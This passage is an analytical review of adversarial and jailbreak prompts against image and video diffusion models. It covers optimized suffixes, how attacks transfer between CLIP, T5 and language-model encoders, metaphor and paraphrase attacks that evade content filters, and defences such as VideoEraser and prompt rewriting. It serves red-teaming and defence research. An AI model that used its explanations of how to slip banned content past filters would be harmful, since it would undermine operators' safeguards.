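
But the researchers were guessing when they credited the rewriter, because they did not compare HunyuanVideo with it on and off. They ran the model through Diffusers, a general library for diffusion models, and do not say whether that setup included the rewriter. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters at a time, four times as many as the whole video generator. They produced the clips on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, with weights compressed to save memory, so the rewriter would have had to run elsewhere. I suspect it didn't run at all, though I'm not confident. They also say that rewriting "neutralizes" inserted words, which is too strong because the attack still caused a 21.4-point drop.

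The comparison between encoders is unreliable whether HunyuanVideo's rewriter was on or off. If it was on, the encoder never received the altered prompt, and HunyuanVideo's scores partly measure the rewriter, Hunyuan-Large. If it was off, something else made the model more robust, and the study can't identify the cause. Running the original and altered prompts with the rewriter on and off, and saving the rewritten text, would fix this. One could also put the same rewriter in front of all four models.

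Rewriting prompts can shift scores considerably even without an attack. In *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), a study of why generated videos often barely move, using a language model to rewrite prompts to ask for motion raised LTX-Video's motion score from 56.9 to 98.6. Adding the same phrase to every prompt raised it to 91.7. Rewriting also made the subjects less consistent and the images worse. Unlike Tencent's rewrites, these specifically asked for motion, and the motion score is a different one. Still, a rewriter that happens to add a few lively verbs could protect a model against a freezing attack, whatever its encoder.

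Whether a rewriter reliably removes a planted word depends on what its developers trained it to do. *WanPE* (2026) describes a rewriter for Wan 3.0's generator that earns a lower reward for leaving out or altering anything the user asked for, because users get annoyed when details vanish. This kind of training would encourage a rewriter to keep "diffuser" and find a place for it in the scene. More explicit prompts also don't help every model equally. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), which tests video models on visual reasoning, spelling out the full solution helped some models, mostly closed ones, and the gains were limited.

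The best on/off comparison comes from ordinary rewording. *VARI* (Zhu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested HunyuanVideo 1.5, the successor model with a Qwen2.5-VL encoder, on 1,400 prompts. Each prompt had five versions with the same meaning, written by one language model and checked by another. In a human audit of 100 sets of versions, 97 kept the same meaning throughout. The researchers then scored the videos on how well they matched the requested objects, actions and relations.

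| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Raw prompts | With Tencent's rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original benchmark prompts | 47.69 | 57.63 |
| Score for the worst of five wordings | 44.47 | 53.09 |
| Gap between the best and worst wording | 4.92 | 6.91 |
| Groups in which some wordings pass and others fail | 11.14% | 7.64% |

Rewriting the prompts improved the videos overall, even for the worst wording, but it widened the gap between the best and worst wordings by about 40%. The rewriter handles each wording separately, so it presumably turns five similar sentences into five long descriptions that differ in new ways. An attacker who can try many wordings benefits from this inconsistency. None of these prompts was adversarial, so this is indirect evidence about attacks.

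### Same encoder, sturdier generator

Zhu and colleagues also made the model much less sensitive to wording by training only the generator and keeping the text encoders frozen.

For each of 5,000 scenes, they wrote five equivalent prompts and generated a clip from each with the same four noise patterns. Automatic judges then picked out clips that showed the scene correctly. The first stage of training teaches the generator to produce the same good clip from all five wordings. If $h_i$ is the generator's prediction for wording $i$, $\bar{h}$ is the average over the $n$ wordings, and $u$ is the prediction that would lead to the good clip, then the training loss splits into two parts:

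$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i-u\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar{h}-u\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i-\bar{h}\|^2$$

The first term on the right is small when the average prediction is correct, and the second is small when the predictions for different wordings agree. For example, if the target is 2 and two wordings give predictions of 1 and 3, the average is correct but the loss is still 1, all from disagreement. A second stage trains the generator to prefer good clips over plausible but wrong ones under every wording.

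After both training stages, the gap between the best and worst wording on HunyuanVideo 1.5 fell from 4.92 to 2.76 points, and the share of groups with mixed success fell from 11.14% to 4.43%. The same training cut the gap from 5.48 to 3.01 on LTX-2.3, a newer version of Lightricks' LTX-2. A model could get results like these by ignoring its prompt, so the researchers also made 200 pairs of prompts that differ in one important detail, such as a count or who does what to whom. The retrained HunyuanVideo 1.5 distinguished these better than before. The researchers have not released their code, and some of them work for the developer of Kling, a commercial video model, so independent replication would be welcome.

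This training worked even though the embeddings for all five wordings stayed the same, so the encoder alone does not determine how sensitive a model is to wording. Zhou and colleagues succeeded with dialect words by doing the reverse, retraining umT5 and leaving Wan's generator unchanged. Apparently, either the encoder or the generator can be trained to compensate for some weaknesses in the other. Two video models with identical encoder weights may therefore differ a lot in how much a given adversarial edit to the prompt degrades their output.

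Sensitivity to wording also varies with the task. *Versatile Editing of Video Content, Actions, and Dynamics without Training* (2026) reports that five ways of describing the same edit to an existing video gave similar results. The evidence is a visual comparison of two scenes, and in video editing the source clip already supplies most of the content, so the prompt determines less of the output.

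Zhu and colleagues tested HunyuanVideo 1.5 and the LTX-2 family, which both encode prompts with a language model, but no model that relies on T5 or CLIP. The older models have been tested with the word attacks and the newer ones with the equivalent wordings, but no model in either study has been tested with both.

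## Do optimized prompts carry over between models with the same or different encoders?

Suppose a search on Stable Diffusion 1.4 finds a suffix that makes the model generate a swan when the prompt asks for a horse. How likely the suffix is to work on another model depends on how much of the text encoder the two models share.

| Relationship | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
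| Same encoder weights | the embedding of every prompt | the generator | CogVideoX and LTX-Video, if their copies of T5-XXL match |
| Same family, other weights | the training method, often the tokenizer | the embeddings and the generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ModelScope |
| Another family | only the text itself | the tokenizer, the embeddings and the generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Wan 2.1 |

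If the weights differ, the suffix may have lost its effect before the generator receives anything.

A search makes this loss worse because it selects extreme cases. It tries tens of thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score on the source encoder, and part of that score usually comes from a peculiarity of that encoder. If scores on encoders A and B are roughly bell-shaped and have correlation $r$ across candidates, a suffix that lies $s_A$ standard deviations above average on A has an expected position on B of

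$$E[s_B \mid s_A] = r\,s_A$$

If $r$ is 0.9, a hypothetical winning suffix that scores 4 standard deviations above average on A would score about 3.6 above average on B, a level that fewer than one random suffix in 6,000 would reach. If $r$ is 0.3, it would score only about 1.2 above average on B, and one random suffix in nine would do as well. Anyone with both encoders can measure $r$ without generating images.

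### Two versions of Stable Diffusion

The clearest test within one family comes from image models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Shahgir and colleagues found that entity-swap suffixes made on either version did not work on the other. Suffixes from both versions also failed on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI model whose design the researchers could only guess at. They give no transfer rates, so some suffixes could still have worked on rare occasions.

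The weakness itself carried over. When Shahgir and colleagues reran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it succeeded in 21.8% of attempts, compared with 26.4% on 2.1. The same two conditions, a target that the generator draws reliably and an encoder that already leans towards it, predicted success on 1.4. Attempts succeeded 55% of the time when both held and 6% when neither did, close to the figures for 2.1. So both versions are open to this kind of attack, but an attacker needs different suffixes for each. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the lack of transfer might make image models harder to attack than language models, but that is only true for an attacker who can't run the target's encoder.

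They attribute the failure to training data, reasoning that the two encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters. But the text encoders differ in size. ViT-H's has about twice as many layers and outputs 1,024 numbers per token instead of 768, so size and data changed together. The initial random weights also differed, and that alone could give two otherwise identical encoders different quirks. The generators differ too, so a suffix could have moved the embedding to the right place on 1.4 and still produced a horse.

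We can rule out the tokenizer, since both encoders use the same vocabulary and split a suffix into the same tokens. The training-data explanation has some support. Struppek and colleagues found that a CLIP version trained on multilingual data did not share the original's associations between foreign letters and cultures, so training data can change at least that kind of association.

OpenCLIP also offers a ViT-L/14 trained on the same kind of web captions as its ViT-H, which makes it possible to separate the effects of training data and size. One would optimize suffixes on the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and score them on the other two encoders. If they score well on ViT-H but badly on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, training data is the likely cause. The opposite result would suggest that size is the cause. If they score badly on both, the suffixes probably exploit quirks specific to each trained network.

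Such a general failure is odd, because many of these suffixes name their target. The suffix that turned a guitar into a piano was "serendipity upright three bank piano", and any CLIP encoder should connect "piano" with a piano. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, though, this suffix needed all five words to work, while two words were enough to turn a red panda into a car. The effect of the extra words may depend on the encoder. Separate transfer rates for suffixes with and without the target's name would help settle this.

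Shahgir and colleagues tested only images. The closest video equivalent would be to run suffixes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ModelScope, which uses ViT-H. Their image results suggest the suffixes would fail, but don't establish this for video.

### From CLIP to T5

Attacks that work on Stable Diffusion often do poorly on Flux, an image model that relies mainly on T5. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) offer two reasons in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, one about what T5's embeddings represent and one about the computation required.

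Jiang and colleagues started from a concept direction, the average difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without a concept. Using 50 prompt pairs about nudity from *Ring-A-Bell!*, an earlier study of concept erasure, they computed the direction in CLIP and in T5 and looked for the vocabulary entries closest to it. CLIP's five nearest words all fit the concept, while T5's were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". They conclude that T5 represents whole sentences and poorly captures which single words are close in meaning, so an attack that depends on that closeness can't be transferred directly to Flux.

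*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a related team, did a simpler version with one word. It compared T5's vector for "nude" with those for the rest of T5's vocabulary, and the nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

These tests may be unfair to T5. The concept direction comes from words inside sentences, while the vocabulary entries are words without any context, and T5's vector for a word depends heavily on context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a panda to a sentence always moves T5's embedding along (0, 1). Embedded alone, "panda" might get the vector (0.9, 0.1), because most of the vector reflects how unusual a one-word text is. If "matter" alone gets (0.1, 0.3), its cosine similarity to the panda direction is 0.95, compared with 0.11 for "panda". The nearest word would then be "matter", even though the direction is exactly right.

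The comparison suits CLIP much better than T5. CLIP was trained to match captions with images by cosine similarity, and many captions are only a few words long. T5 was trained to fill gaps in running text, which never required its cosine similarities to be meaningful. The one-word test avoids the mismatch between sentences and words, but it still uses words out of context.

A fairer test would put every candidate into the same sentence, such as "a ___ drinking coffee in a cafe", and subtract the embedding of that sentence with a neutral word in the gap. The differences would show which candidates move the embedding along the panda direction. If "matter" still ranked above "panda" with T5, the diagnosis would be much stronger.

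There is other evidence that T5's embeddings record what individual words mean. LTX-Video, whose only text encoder is T5, can draw a panda when the prompt mentions one. Zhou and colleagues improved Wan's handling of dialect words by increasing the cosine similarity between umT5's embeddings of equivalent prompts, so whole-prompt similarity is evidently useful in the T5 family. Fan and colleagues report that Flux still drew the right thing when they changed "soccer" to "soccerrs" or "Nike" to "Nikke". The misspellings got past a simple defence that cancels the attention paid to the original word. Flux's CLIP encoder may have helped, so this isn't a pure test of T5.

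The diagnosis also concerns running a new search on T5 with a method designed for CLIP, which is a narrower question than whether prompts transfer. A prompt that a CLIP search has already produced is a string of text, and its effect on a T5 model depends on the vectors T5 gives to its words and fragments. The nearest-word test is weak evidence about that effect.

The argument about computing time is more straightforward. T5's output in Flux can have 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, nearly 18 times the size of CLIP's 77 vectors of 768. Jiang and colleagues say that optimizing a single prompt on Flux can take more than 20 minutes, compared with about half a minute to generate an image. This makes testing thousands of prompts slow, but it wouldn't deter someone who wants one prompt for a video model, since HunyuanVideo can take longer than that to generate a single clip.

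Results on Flux also vary a lot with the attack. Fan and colleagues tested published attacks on concept-erased versions of Flux. Depending on the erasure method, one attack succeeded 11% to 36% of the time and another 69% to 98%. Having T5 therefore does not protect a model in general, whatever explains the weaker attack's results. Flux is also a mixed case, because it takes a summary vector from the same CLIP ViT-L/14 as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

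### Old prompts on video models

The most direct video evidence comes from *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence that suppresses a chosen concept while a video model runs, without retraining it. The paper applies this defence to five video models and lists the image model behind four of them, which determines those four models' encoders.

| Video model | Starting point | Text encoder | Relationship to Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder | Adversarial prompts |
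|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | same weights | yes |
| LaVie | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | same weights | no |
| ZeroScope | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | same family | no |
| ModelScope | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | same family | no |
| CogVideoX | a diffusion transformer | T5-XXL | another family | no |

These models cover all three relationships, but Xu and colleagues replayed adversarial prompts only on AnimateDiff. They tested the other four with plain requests for a chain saw and a French horn. Running the same adversarial prompts on ModelScope and CogVideoX would have provided a first comparison of encoders on video.

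The prompts came from four published collections that researchers had made with Stable Diffusion or its text encoder to elicit explicit imagery. Across seven sets of prompts, 56% to 96% of AnimateDiff's clips contained explicit imagery without a defence (unweighted average about 77%), and 11% to 39% did with VideoEraser (about 25%).

A success rate of 77% between models with the same encoder weights may not be due to the shared encoder. AnimateDiff also keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5's image layers and adds others for motion, so a prompt could succeed because of a quirk in the generator that both models have.

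The prompts also contain readable words. In one set, the search only inserted tokens into an existing description, about one for every three original tokens, so most of each prompt is still the original request. Without a defence, AnimateDiff would not block a plain request, so the readable part alone might produce the same clip. Researchers developed these prompts to get past defences, so their success on a model without one is weak evidence that the optimized part still works.

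The scoring is lenient as well. A clip counts as a success if a detector flags any of its 16 frames. If the detector had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each frame, it would flag about 15% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the actual rate would be lower, but Xu and colleagues don't report it.

They also ran a harmless version of the test. GPT-4o wrote 100 prompts describing cars in various scenes, and they turned these into adversarial prompts using a concept direction for "car". A classifier detected at least one of 14 kinds of vehicle in 78% of AnimateDiff's clips, in 38% with a negative prompt (text that guidance steers away from), and in 16% with VideoEraser. This test has the same problem, since the starting prompts were already about cars.

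### How VideoEraser changes the embedding

VideoEraser works in two stages, and the first one acts on the text embedding. It averages the prompt's token vectors into one vector, $e$, and does the same for the concept it should erase. It then masks each token in turn and recomputes the average, $e^{(i)}$. For every token it calculates

$$d_i = \frac{\lVert P^{\perp} e^{(i)} \rVert}{\lVert P^{\perp} e \rVert}$$

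where $P^{\perp}$ removes the part of a vector that points along the concept. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt moves away from the concept when token $i$ is missing. VideoEraser treats a token as a trigger if the ratio is at least 1.01.

Suppose the concept is "panda", its vector is (0, 1), and the prompt has just three tokens: "panda" at (0.2, 1.0), "coffee" at (1.0, 0.1) and "cafe" at (0.9, 0.1). Their average is (0.7, 0.4), and removing the part along the concept leaves a length of 0.7. Without "panda" the average is (0.95, 0.1), so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.7, or 1.36. Without "coffee" it is 0.79, and without "cafe" 0.86. Only "panda" is a trigger. (A real encoder would also change the other vectors when a token is masked.)

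To replace the trigger's vector, the method then deletes the part along the concept, which turns (0.2, 1.0) into (0.2, 0), and projects the result onto the direction of the prompt's average. This gives about (0.15, 0.09), so the panda coordinate falls from 1.0 to 0.09. The generator still receives the right number of tokens, but every replaced token now points in the same direction as the prompt's average, so the trigger no longer has a meaning of its own.

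The second stage works in the generator. At each denoising step, it also computes the prediction for the unwanted concept and pushes the video away from it.

Xu and colleagues tested the stages separately on three of the seven prompt sets. The embedding stage alone lowered the adversarial prompts' success rate from 93–96% to 61–67%, so most of the prompts still worked after the change to the embedding. The generator stage alone lowered the rate to 36–42%, and both stages together lowered it to 26–35%.

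The embedding stage was about as weak against ordinary words as against the adversarial prompts. For the plain prompt "a video of a garbage truck", it lowered the classifier's average score for a garbage truck from 73.9% to 48.4%, a reduction of about a third. The reduction for the adversarial prompts was between 30% and 34%. This similarity is only weak evidence that the adversarial prompts worked mainly by describing their subject in ordinary terms, because the two tests used different concepts and detectors.

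Making the first stage stricter is not an easy fix. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that a 0.1% increase was enough to mark a token, the method changed so many harmless words that the score for unrelated objects fell from 58.7% to 18.3%.

### A replay on a T5 video model

Fan and colleagues ran one of the same prompt collections on Open-Sora 2.0, a video model that uses T5. A detector flagged 28.6% of the frames, a figure that is not comparable with the AnimateDiff rates because those are shares of clips. Fan and colleagues describe the collection as short, stylized prompts about explicit artwork, which suggests that many of the prompts are readable.

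They also tested long, detailed descriptions of the same kind of content, and the detector flagged 58.6% of those frames, so the adversarial collection was only half as effective as ordinary detailed writing. VideoEraser reduced the rates to 10.1% for the adversarial prompts and 21.5% for the detailed descriptions. Both are just over a third of their starting values, so the defence again affected the two kinds of prompt about equally. An effect on a T5 model does not show that CLIP quirks carry over to T5, since ordinary words would have the same effect.

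### Correcting a transfer rate for chance

With a baseline, which is how often the result appears without the optimized tokens, one can calculate how much of the prompt's extra effect survived the move:

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - b}{p_{\text{source}} - b}$$

where $p_{\text{source}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the success rates on the two models and $b$ is the baseline. A value of 100% means that the whole effect carried over, and 0% means that the prompt does no better than the baseline.

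As a made-up example, suppose a set of suffixes turns horses into swans in 60% of the source model's clips, and swans appear in 5% of clips without the suffixes.

| New model | Success rate | Share of the source rate | Corrected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder | 45% | 75% | (45 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 73% |
| Other encoder | 8% | 13% | (8 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 5% |

The correction barely changes the result for the same encoder, but it removes most of the apparent transfer to the other one.

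The transfer estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The unaltered prompt measures how often a swan appears anyway, and random tokens of the same length measure how much any added text degrades the output. Adding the plain word "swan" measures how much of the effect comes from naming the target, and is the most demanding baseline for suffixes like those of Shahgir and colleagues. If the plain word produced swans in 40% of clips on both models, the corrected transfer to the model with the same encoder would be (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 25%, instead of 73%.

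Baselines can also differ between models. Suppose the new model generates swans in 30% of clips without any suffix. Subtracting each model's own baseline from its rate then gives (45 − 30) / (60 − 5), or about 27%.

Small samples make low transfer values unreliable. With 100 clips for each rate, chance errors in the 8% and 5% rates alone give a range of about −7% to 18% for the corrected transfer to the model with the other encoder, so such a study could not distinguish a little transfer from none. The same errors give a range of roughly 53% to 92% for the model with the same encoder, so the difference between the two models would still be clear.

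Researchers also need to remeasure the success rate on the source model with fresh noise. If they keep only the suffixes that worked once, that rate is 100% by construction, even though some of the successes were luck. Without a new measurement, chance failures on the second model look like failures to transfer.

The two closest studies don't give enough data for this calculation. Shahgir and colleagues report source rates but no rates on the new models. Xu and colleagues report rates on AnimateDiff, but no source rates and no test without the optimized tokens.

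### Several encoders, or an unknown one

The three relationships assume that each model has one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3, an image model, has three encoders, which are CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger OpenCLIP encoder and T5-XXL. The first has the same weights as the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the second belongs to the same family, and the third belongs to a different family. HunyuanVideo also overlaps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, since it uses the same CLIP ViT-L/14 alongside a language model. A success rate on such a model can't be assigned to any one of the three relationships without more work.

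For open models, the extra work is manageable, because software often lets a user send different text to each encoder. One can run the altered prompt through CLIP and the original through the language model, then swap them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline is 5%, and the altered prompt succeeds in 45% of clips when both encoders receive it, 10% when only CLIP does, and 38% when only the language model does. The effect then comes mostly through the language model, even if the search used CLIP. It is also quite possible that neither encoder would be enough alone, because the generator may draw a swan only when both encoders' outputs indicate one.

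This test doesn't work on a commercial service with an undisclosed encoder. If a prompt optimized on an open model works there, the service may use the same encoder, the readable words may have been enough, or prompt rewriting may have turned a garbled request into a clear one. If the prompt fails, the encoder may be different, the rewriter may have dropped the odd words, or a filter may have blocked the request. A blocked request gives no information about the encoder, so a study should count refusals separately from clips that show the wrong thing.

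The failure on DALL·E 3 is hard to interpret. Shahgir and colleagues assume that its architecture and training data are different, which is plausible. But OpenAI also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before DALL·E 3 generates an image. The rewriter might well remove "serendipity upright three bank piano" from a sentence about a guitar, in which case the suffix would never have reached the text encoder.

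## Do encoders that understand language better make paraphrase attacks easier?

An optimized suffix usually exploits the quirks of one encoder, so it tends to stop working when the encoder changes. A paraphrase relies on the ordinary meaning of words, which any good encoder should capture, so it ought to transfer better. Paraphrases might even work better on newer video models, because their encoders capture more meaning.

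For a paraphrase to succeed, the filter has to miss the meaning, and the encoder and generator together have to recover it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{shown} \mid \text{miss})$$

Here $P(\text{miss})$ is the chance that the filter lets the prompt through, and $P(\text{shown} \mid \text{miss})$ is the chance that the video then shows the banned content. A better encoder should raise the second factor, while the first stays the same unless the operator also improves the filter.

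### A filter that bans elephants

Suppose a service blocks every prompt that contains the word "elephant", and a user writes "a huge grey animal with a trunk, tusks and wide flapping ears crosses a dusty plain". The filter lets this prompt through, so the attack succeeds whenever the video model shows an elephant. If an older model does so in 40% of clips and a newer one in 80%, the upgrade doubles the attack's success rate.

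Suppose the operator installs a filter that catches 70 of 100 such descriptions. How much this helps depends on which 70 it catches. The newer model draws an elephant for 80 of the 100. If all 70 are among those 80, only 10 descriptions succeed. If the 70 include the 20 that the model would have drawn wrongly, 30 succeed. The operator therefore needs a filter that recognizes the same descriptions as the video model, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure.

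The kind of description also matters. The prompt above lists visible parts, and a generator might assemble an elephant from a trunk, tusks and ears even if the encoder never connects them with the animal's name. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's tendency to treat text as a bag of words to its training, but a bag of words is nearly enough for this prompt. "The heaviest animal living on land" mentions no visible parts, so some component has to encode the fact, and an encoder trained on large amounts of text should have its biggest advantage on such prompts. "A grey mountain on the move" is a metaphor, and a model that interprets it literally will draw a mountain.

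### Do stronger encoders recover indirect descriptions?

An early comparison on images favors T5 over CLIP. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Imagen paper, compares two generators of the same size, one trained with each encoder, and reports that human raters found the T5 pictures a better match to the prompt in all 11 categories of a test called DrawBench. The category closest to the elephant prompt consists of long, complex descriptions of objects. The pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, and a preference between two pictures doesn't show how often either one contained the right object.

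The best evidence on newer encoders comes from the GRAN-TED study. Li and colleagues trained image generators with different encoders and scored them on GenAI-Bench, which measures how well an output matches a complex prompt. The generator with umT5 scored 54.7, the one with Qwen2.5-VL-7B 71.2, and the one with the study's own encoder 77.4. The Wan team found a near tie between umT5 and a Qwen vision-language model, but that may be largely because they used Fréchet Inception Distance, which is a poor measure of whether images match their prompts.

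The ranking also depends on how an encoder's vectors are combined. On the study's text-only test, where guessing scores about 25%, umT5 scored 44.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.4% when a small trained network combined the vectors. With a plain average of the vectors, umT5 led by 50.6% to 42.6%. The trained network imitates a generator more closely, because a generator also learns which vectors to use. But in a filter or an attack that averages the vectors, Qwen3-VL would look worse than umT5.

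Neither measurement covers objects that a prompt describes without naming, such as an elephant described only by its trunk and tusks. It would be fairly easy to test this directly with the GRAN-TED generators by giving each one a few hundred descriptions of everyday objects, without the names, and counting how often the object appears.

The closest existing study is ImplicitBench, a set of prompts that hint at something without naming it. For the harmless prompts, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024, *Position*) had GPT-4 describe more than 200 well-known things, such as landmarks, foods and logos. The Eiffel Tower, for example, became an "iconic iron lattice tower" in France. Six image models made four images from each description. GPT-4V, a model that answers questions about images, checked whether they showed the target, and people also checked. The models could often draw the unnamed thing,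 and models that generally followed prompts more closely tended to do better on this test.

Yang and colleagues found that the closed commercial models did best and pointed to their larger training sets. The models' encoders could also explain the result, but so could prompt rewriting. The rewriter in DALL·E 3, one of the commercial models, could have put the words "Eiffel Tower" back into the prompt. The open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, all rely on CLIP. Their successes show that an encoder doesn't need a language model's training to handle this kind of hint, at least for famous things that many captions describe.

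### What the generator does with a metaphor

An image model may draw a figure of speech literally even if its encoder distinguishes figurative from literal language. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied image models that draw things a prompt only mentions. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one model put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. On figurative prompts, eight image systems wrongly drew the comparison in 32% to 62% of images. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce because the researchers kept prompts that had already caused trouble for one model.

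Huang and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the embeddings of CLIP-L, CLIP-bigG, T5-XXL and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probes separated figurative from literal prompts with 81% to 100% accuracy, so the embeddings of all four, including both versions of CLIP, encode the difference. But probe accuracy was not consistently linked to what the generator drew. Inside the generator, things the prompt only mentioned got almost as much attention as things it requested, and the words that should have suppressed them got less attention than ordinary words.

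This counts against the claim that better encoders help paraphrase attacks. A generator that draws a tiger because the prompt contains the word "tiger" may also draw a mountain because the prompt contains the word "mountain", even if the encoder represents the metaphor well. If the bottleneck is in the generator, replacing CLIP with a language model will help with plain descriptions more than with figurative ones.

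### Do success rates rise with the encoder?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, found that fluent, indirect prompts made against Stable Diffusion 1.4 were less successful on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. As judged by a classifier, they succeeded about 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 69% on each newer model. This is the opposite of the simple prediction that paraphrases should do better on the newer models because they add T5 to CLIP.

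The success rate fell slightly instead of rising, but the comparison is biased toward a higher rate on the older model. A search had selected these prompts because they worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so some drop was likely even if all three models were equally vulnerable to paraphrase attacks.

Part of the drop may also come from the image filter. All three models had the same prompt and image filters, which together blocked about 6 percentage points more attempts on the newer models. The prompts were identical, so the extra blocks probably came from the image filter. If every one of those blocked pictures would otherwise have counted as a success, they account for more than half of the drop. The newer models may have drawn the hidden subject more clearly, which made it easier to detect. Selection could also explain the extra blocks, since the search had favored prompts whose pictures passed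 the filter on the older model.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (May 2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues make a broader comparison of four image models without filters. They ran existing sets of harmful prompts on each model, made ten images per prompt, and checked the images with two automatic detectors. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's ten images was harmful, and the share of all images that were harmful.

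| Image model | Text encoder | Set A, any of ten | Set A, all images | Set B, any of ten | Set B, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | CLIP and T5 | 54% | 25% | 43% | 13% |
| PixArt | T5 | 66% | 43% | 61% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | two CLIP encoders and T5 | 78% | 46% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 42% | 86% | 37% |

Qwen-Image, the only model here with a language-model encoder, has the highest rates on set B. On set A, its rate matches Stable Diffusion 3.5's, and PixArt's is slightly higher when every image counts separately. The three models with T5 differ by as much as 24 points on set A, so the type of encoder cannot be the main cause of the differences there.

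The comparison includes no model that relies on CLIP alone, and nobody wrote these prompts to evade a filter, so it mostly measures how readily each model generates harmful content on request. Xue and colleagues also generated FLUX.1's images at 256 by 256 pixels, while Huang and colleagues give 1,024 by 1,024 as the default for most image generators. FLUX.1's low rates could partly reflect poor image quality at the smaller size.

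### The video models with known encoders both use T5

Research on video models adds very little to this comparison. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for video models, tested prompts from a published jailbreak collection on five systems. Without added defences, 52.9% of attempts succeeded on Open-Sora and 55.6% on CogVideoX. Both models use T5, so their similar rates are consistent with the idea that the encoder matters, but they don't show how a model with a different encoder would do.

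The other three systems are commercial services with undisclosed encoders. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time on Pika, 29% on Luma and 76% on Kling. These services have their own filters and may rewrite prompts, so the differences may have nothing to do with how their encoders handle language. In the synonym-swap tests on four video models, HunyuanVideo, which uses a language model as its encoder, lost about as much as ModelScope, which uses CLIP, but a swap that changes a prompt's meaning is a poor test of paraphrasing.

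GRAN-TED also included five video generators, all with language-model encoders. Their GenAI-Bench scores ranged from 65 to 80 and rose with the encoders' text-only scores, so better encoders can improve how well video models follow prompts. Paraphrase attacks depend on this ability, although the study didn't test filters or prompts that describe an object without naming it.

### Other reasons for a difference between models

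A generator can draw an elephant from a description only if its training data contained enough elephants. If a developer removed most of them, the model would fail on good descriptions whatever its encoder. Xue and colleagues found the lowest rates on set A for sexual content, on all four models, and suggest that developers may have suppressed it. The results from Zhang and colleagues show a similar pattern, with nearly nine tenths of the drop on the newer models coming from two of the four kinds of content and the other two barely changing. A better general grasp of language should affect all four kinds, while training data can easily differ by subject.

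Generators also differ in how well they combine ideas. The elephant prompt needs a trunk on the animal's face, so a model that draws a grey animal beside a tree trunk has missed the meaning even though it has drawn every word. PixArt and FLUX.1 both use T5 but differ in size and design, and one may combine ideas better than the other. A stronger encoder usually comes with a larger generator and better captions, so comparing released models can't separate the effects of each. Training the same kind of generator with several encoders, as GRAN-TED does, can isolate the encoder's effect.

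The way a study counts successes may also favor some models. A lenient judge might accept a hippopotamus as an elephant, and a stricter one might reject a cartoon elephant. Xue and colleagues warn that detectors may have been trained on few examples of some kinds of content, so a low success rate could mean that the detector missed the content. Counting an attack as successful if any of ten images is a hit also lets rare accidents inflate the rate.

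To measure such accidents, Huang and colleagues replaced the target in each prompt with a blank, generated images from the edited prompt, and counted how often the target still appeared. For the elephant prompt, this would mean removing the description of the animal, keeping the description of the plain, and counting how often the model still adds elephants.

### The filter can use a better encoder too

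The argument depends on the operator improving the generator's encoder but not the filter. But the operator can use the same language models for filtering, and a filter that can connect a trunk and tusks with an elephant can recognize the same paraphrases as the encoder.

Liang and colleagues' results on Open-Sora somewhat support this reply. They used the jailbreak collection, in which the meaning of the prompts is often disguised, and a second set of more openly worded requests.

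| Defence on Open-Sora | Success, disguised prompts | Success, open prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Keyword filter | 42.1% | 31.4% |
| Language-model rewriting and checks on the finished video | 17.2% | 16.8% |

The keyword filter removed about a third of the successful attacks on open prompts but only a fifth on disguised ones, a weakness that paraphrases exploit. The combined defence removed about two thirds on both. A toxicity classifier based on BERT, a much smaller language model, made no difference on the disguised prompts. The open set has only 50 prompts, and the combined figure doesn't separate the contributions of the language model and the video checks.

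Yang and colleagues also found that Midjourney, an image service, blocked more subtle requests than the DALL·E models did. A model that can draw something the prompt doesn't name can apparently also have a filter that recognizes it, though the researchers could see only what Midjourney refused, not how its filtering worked.

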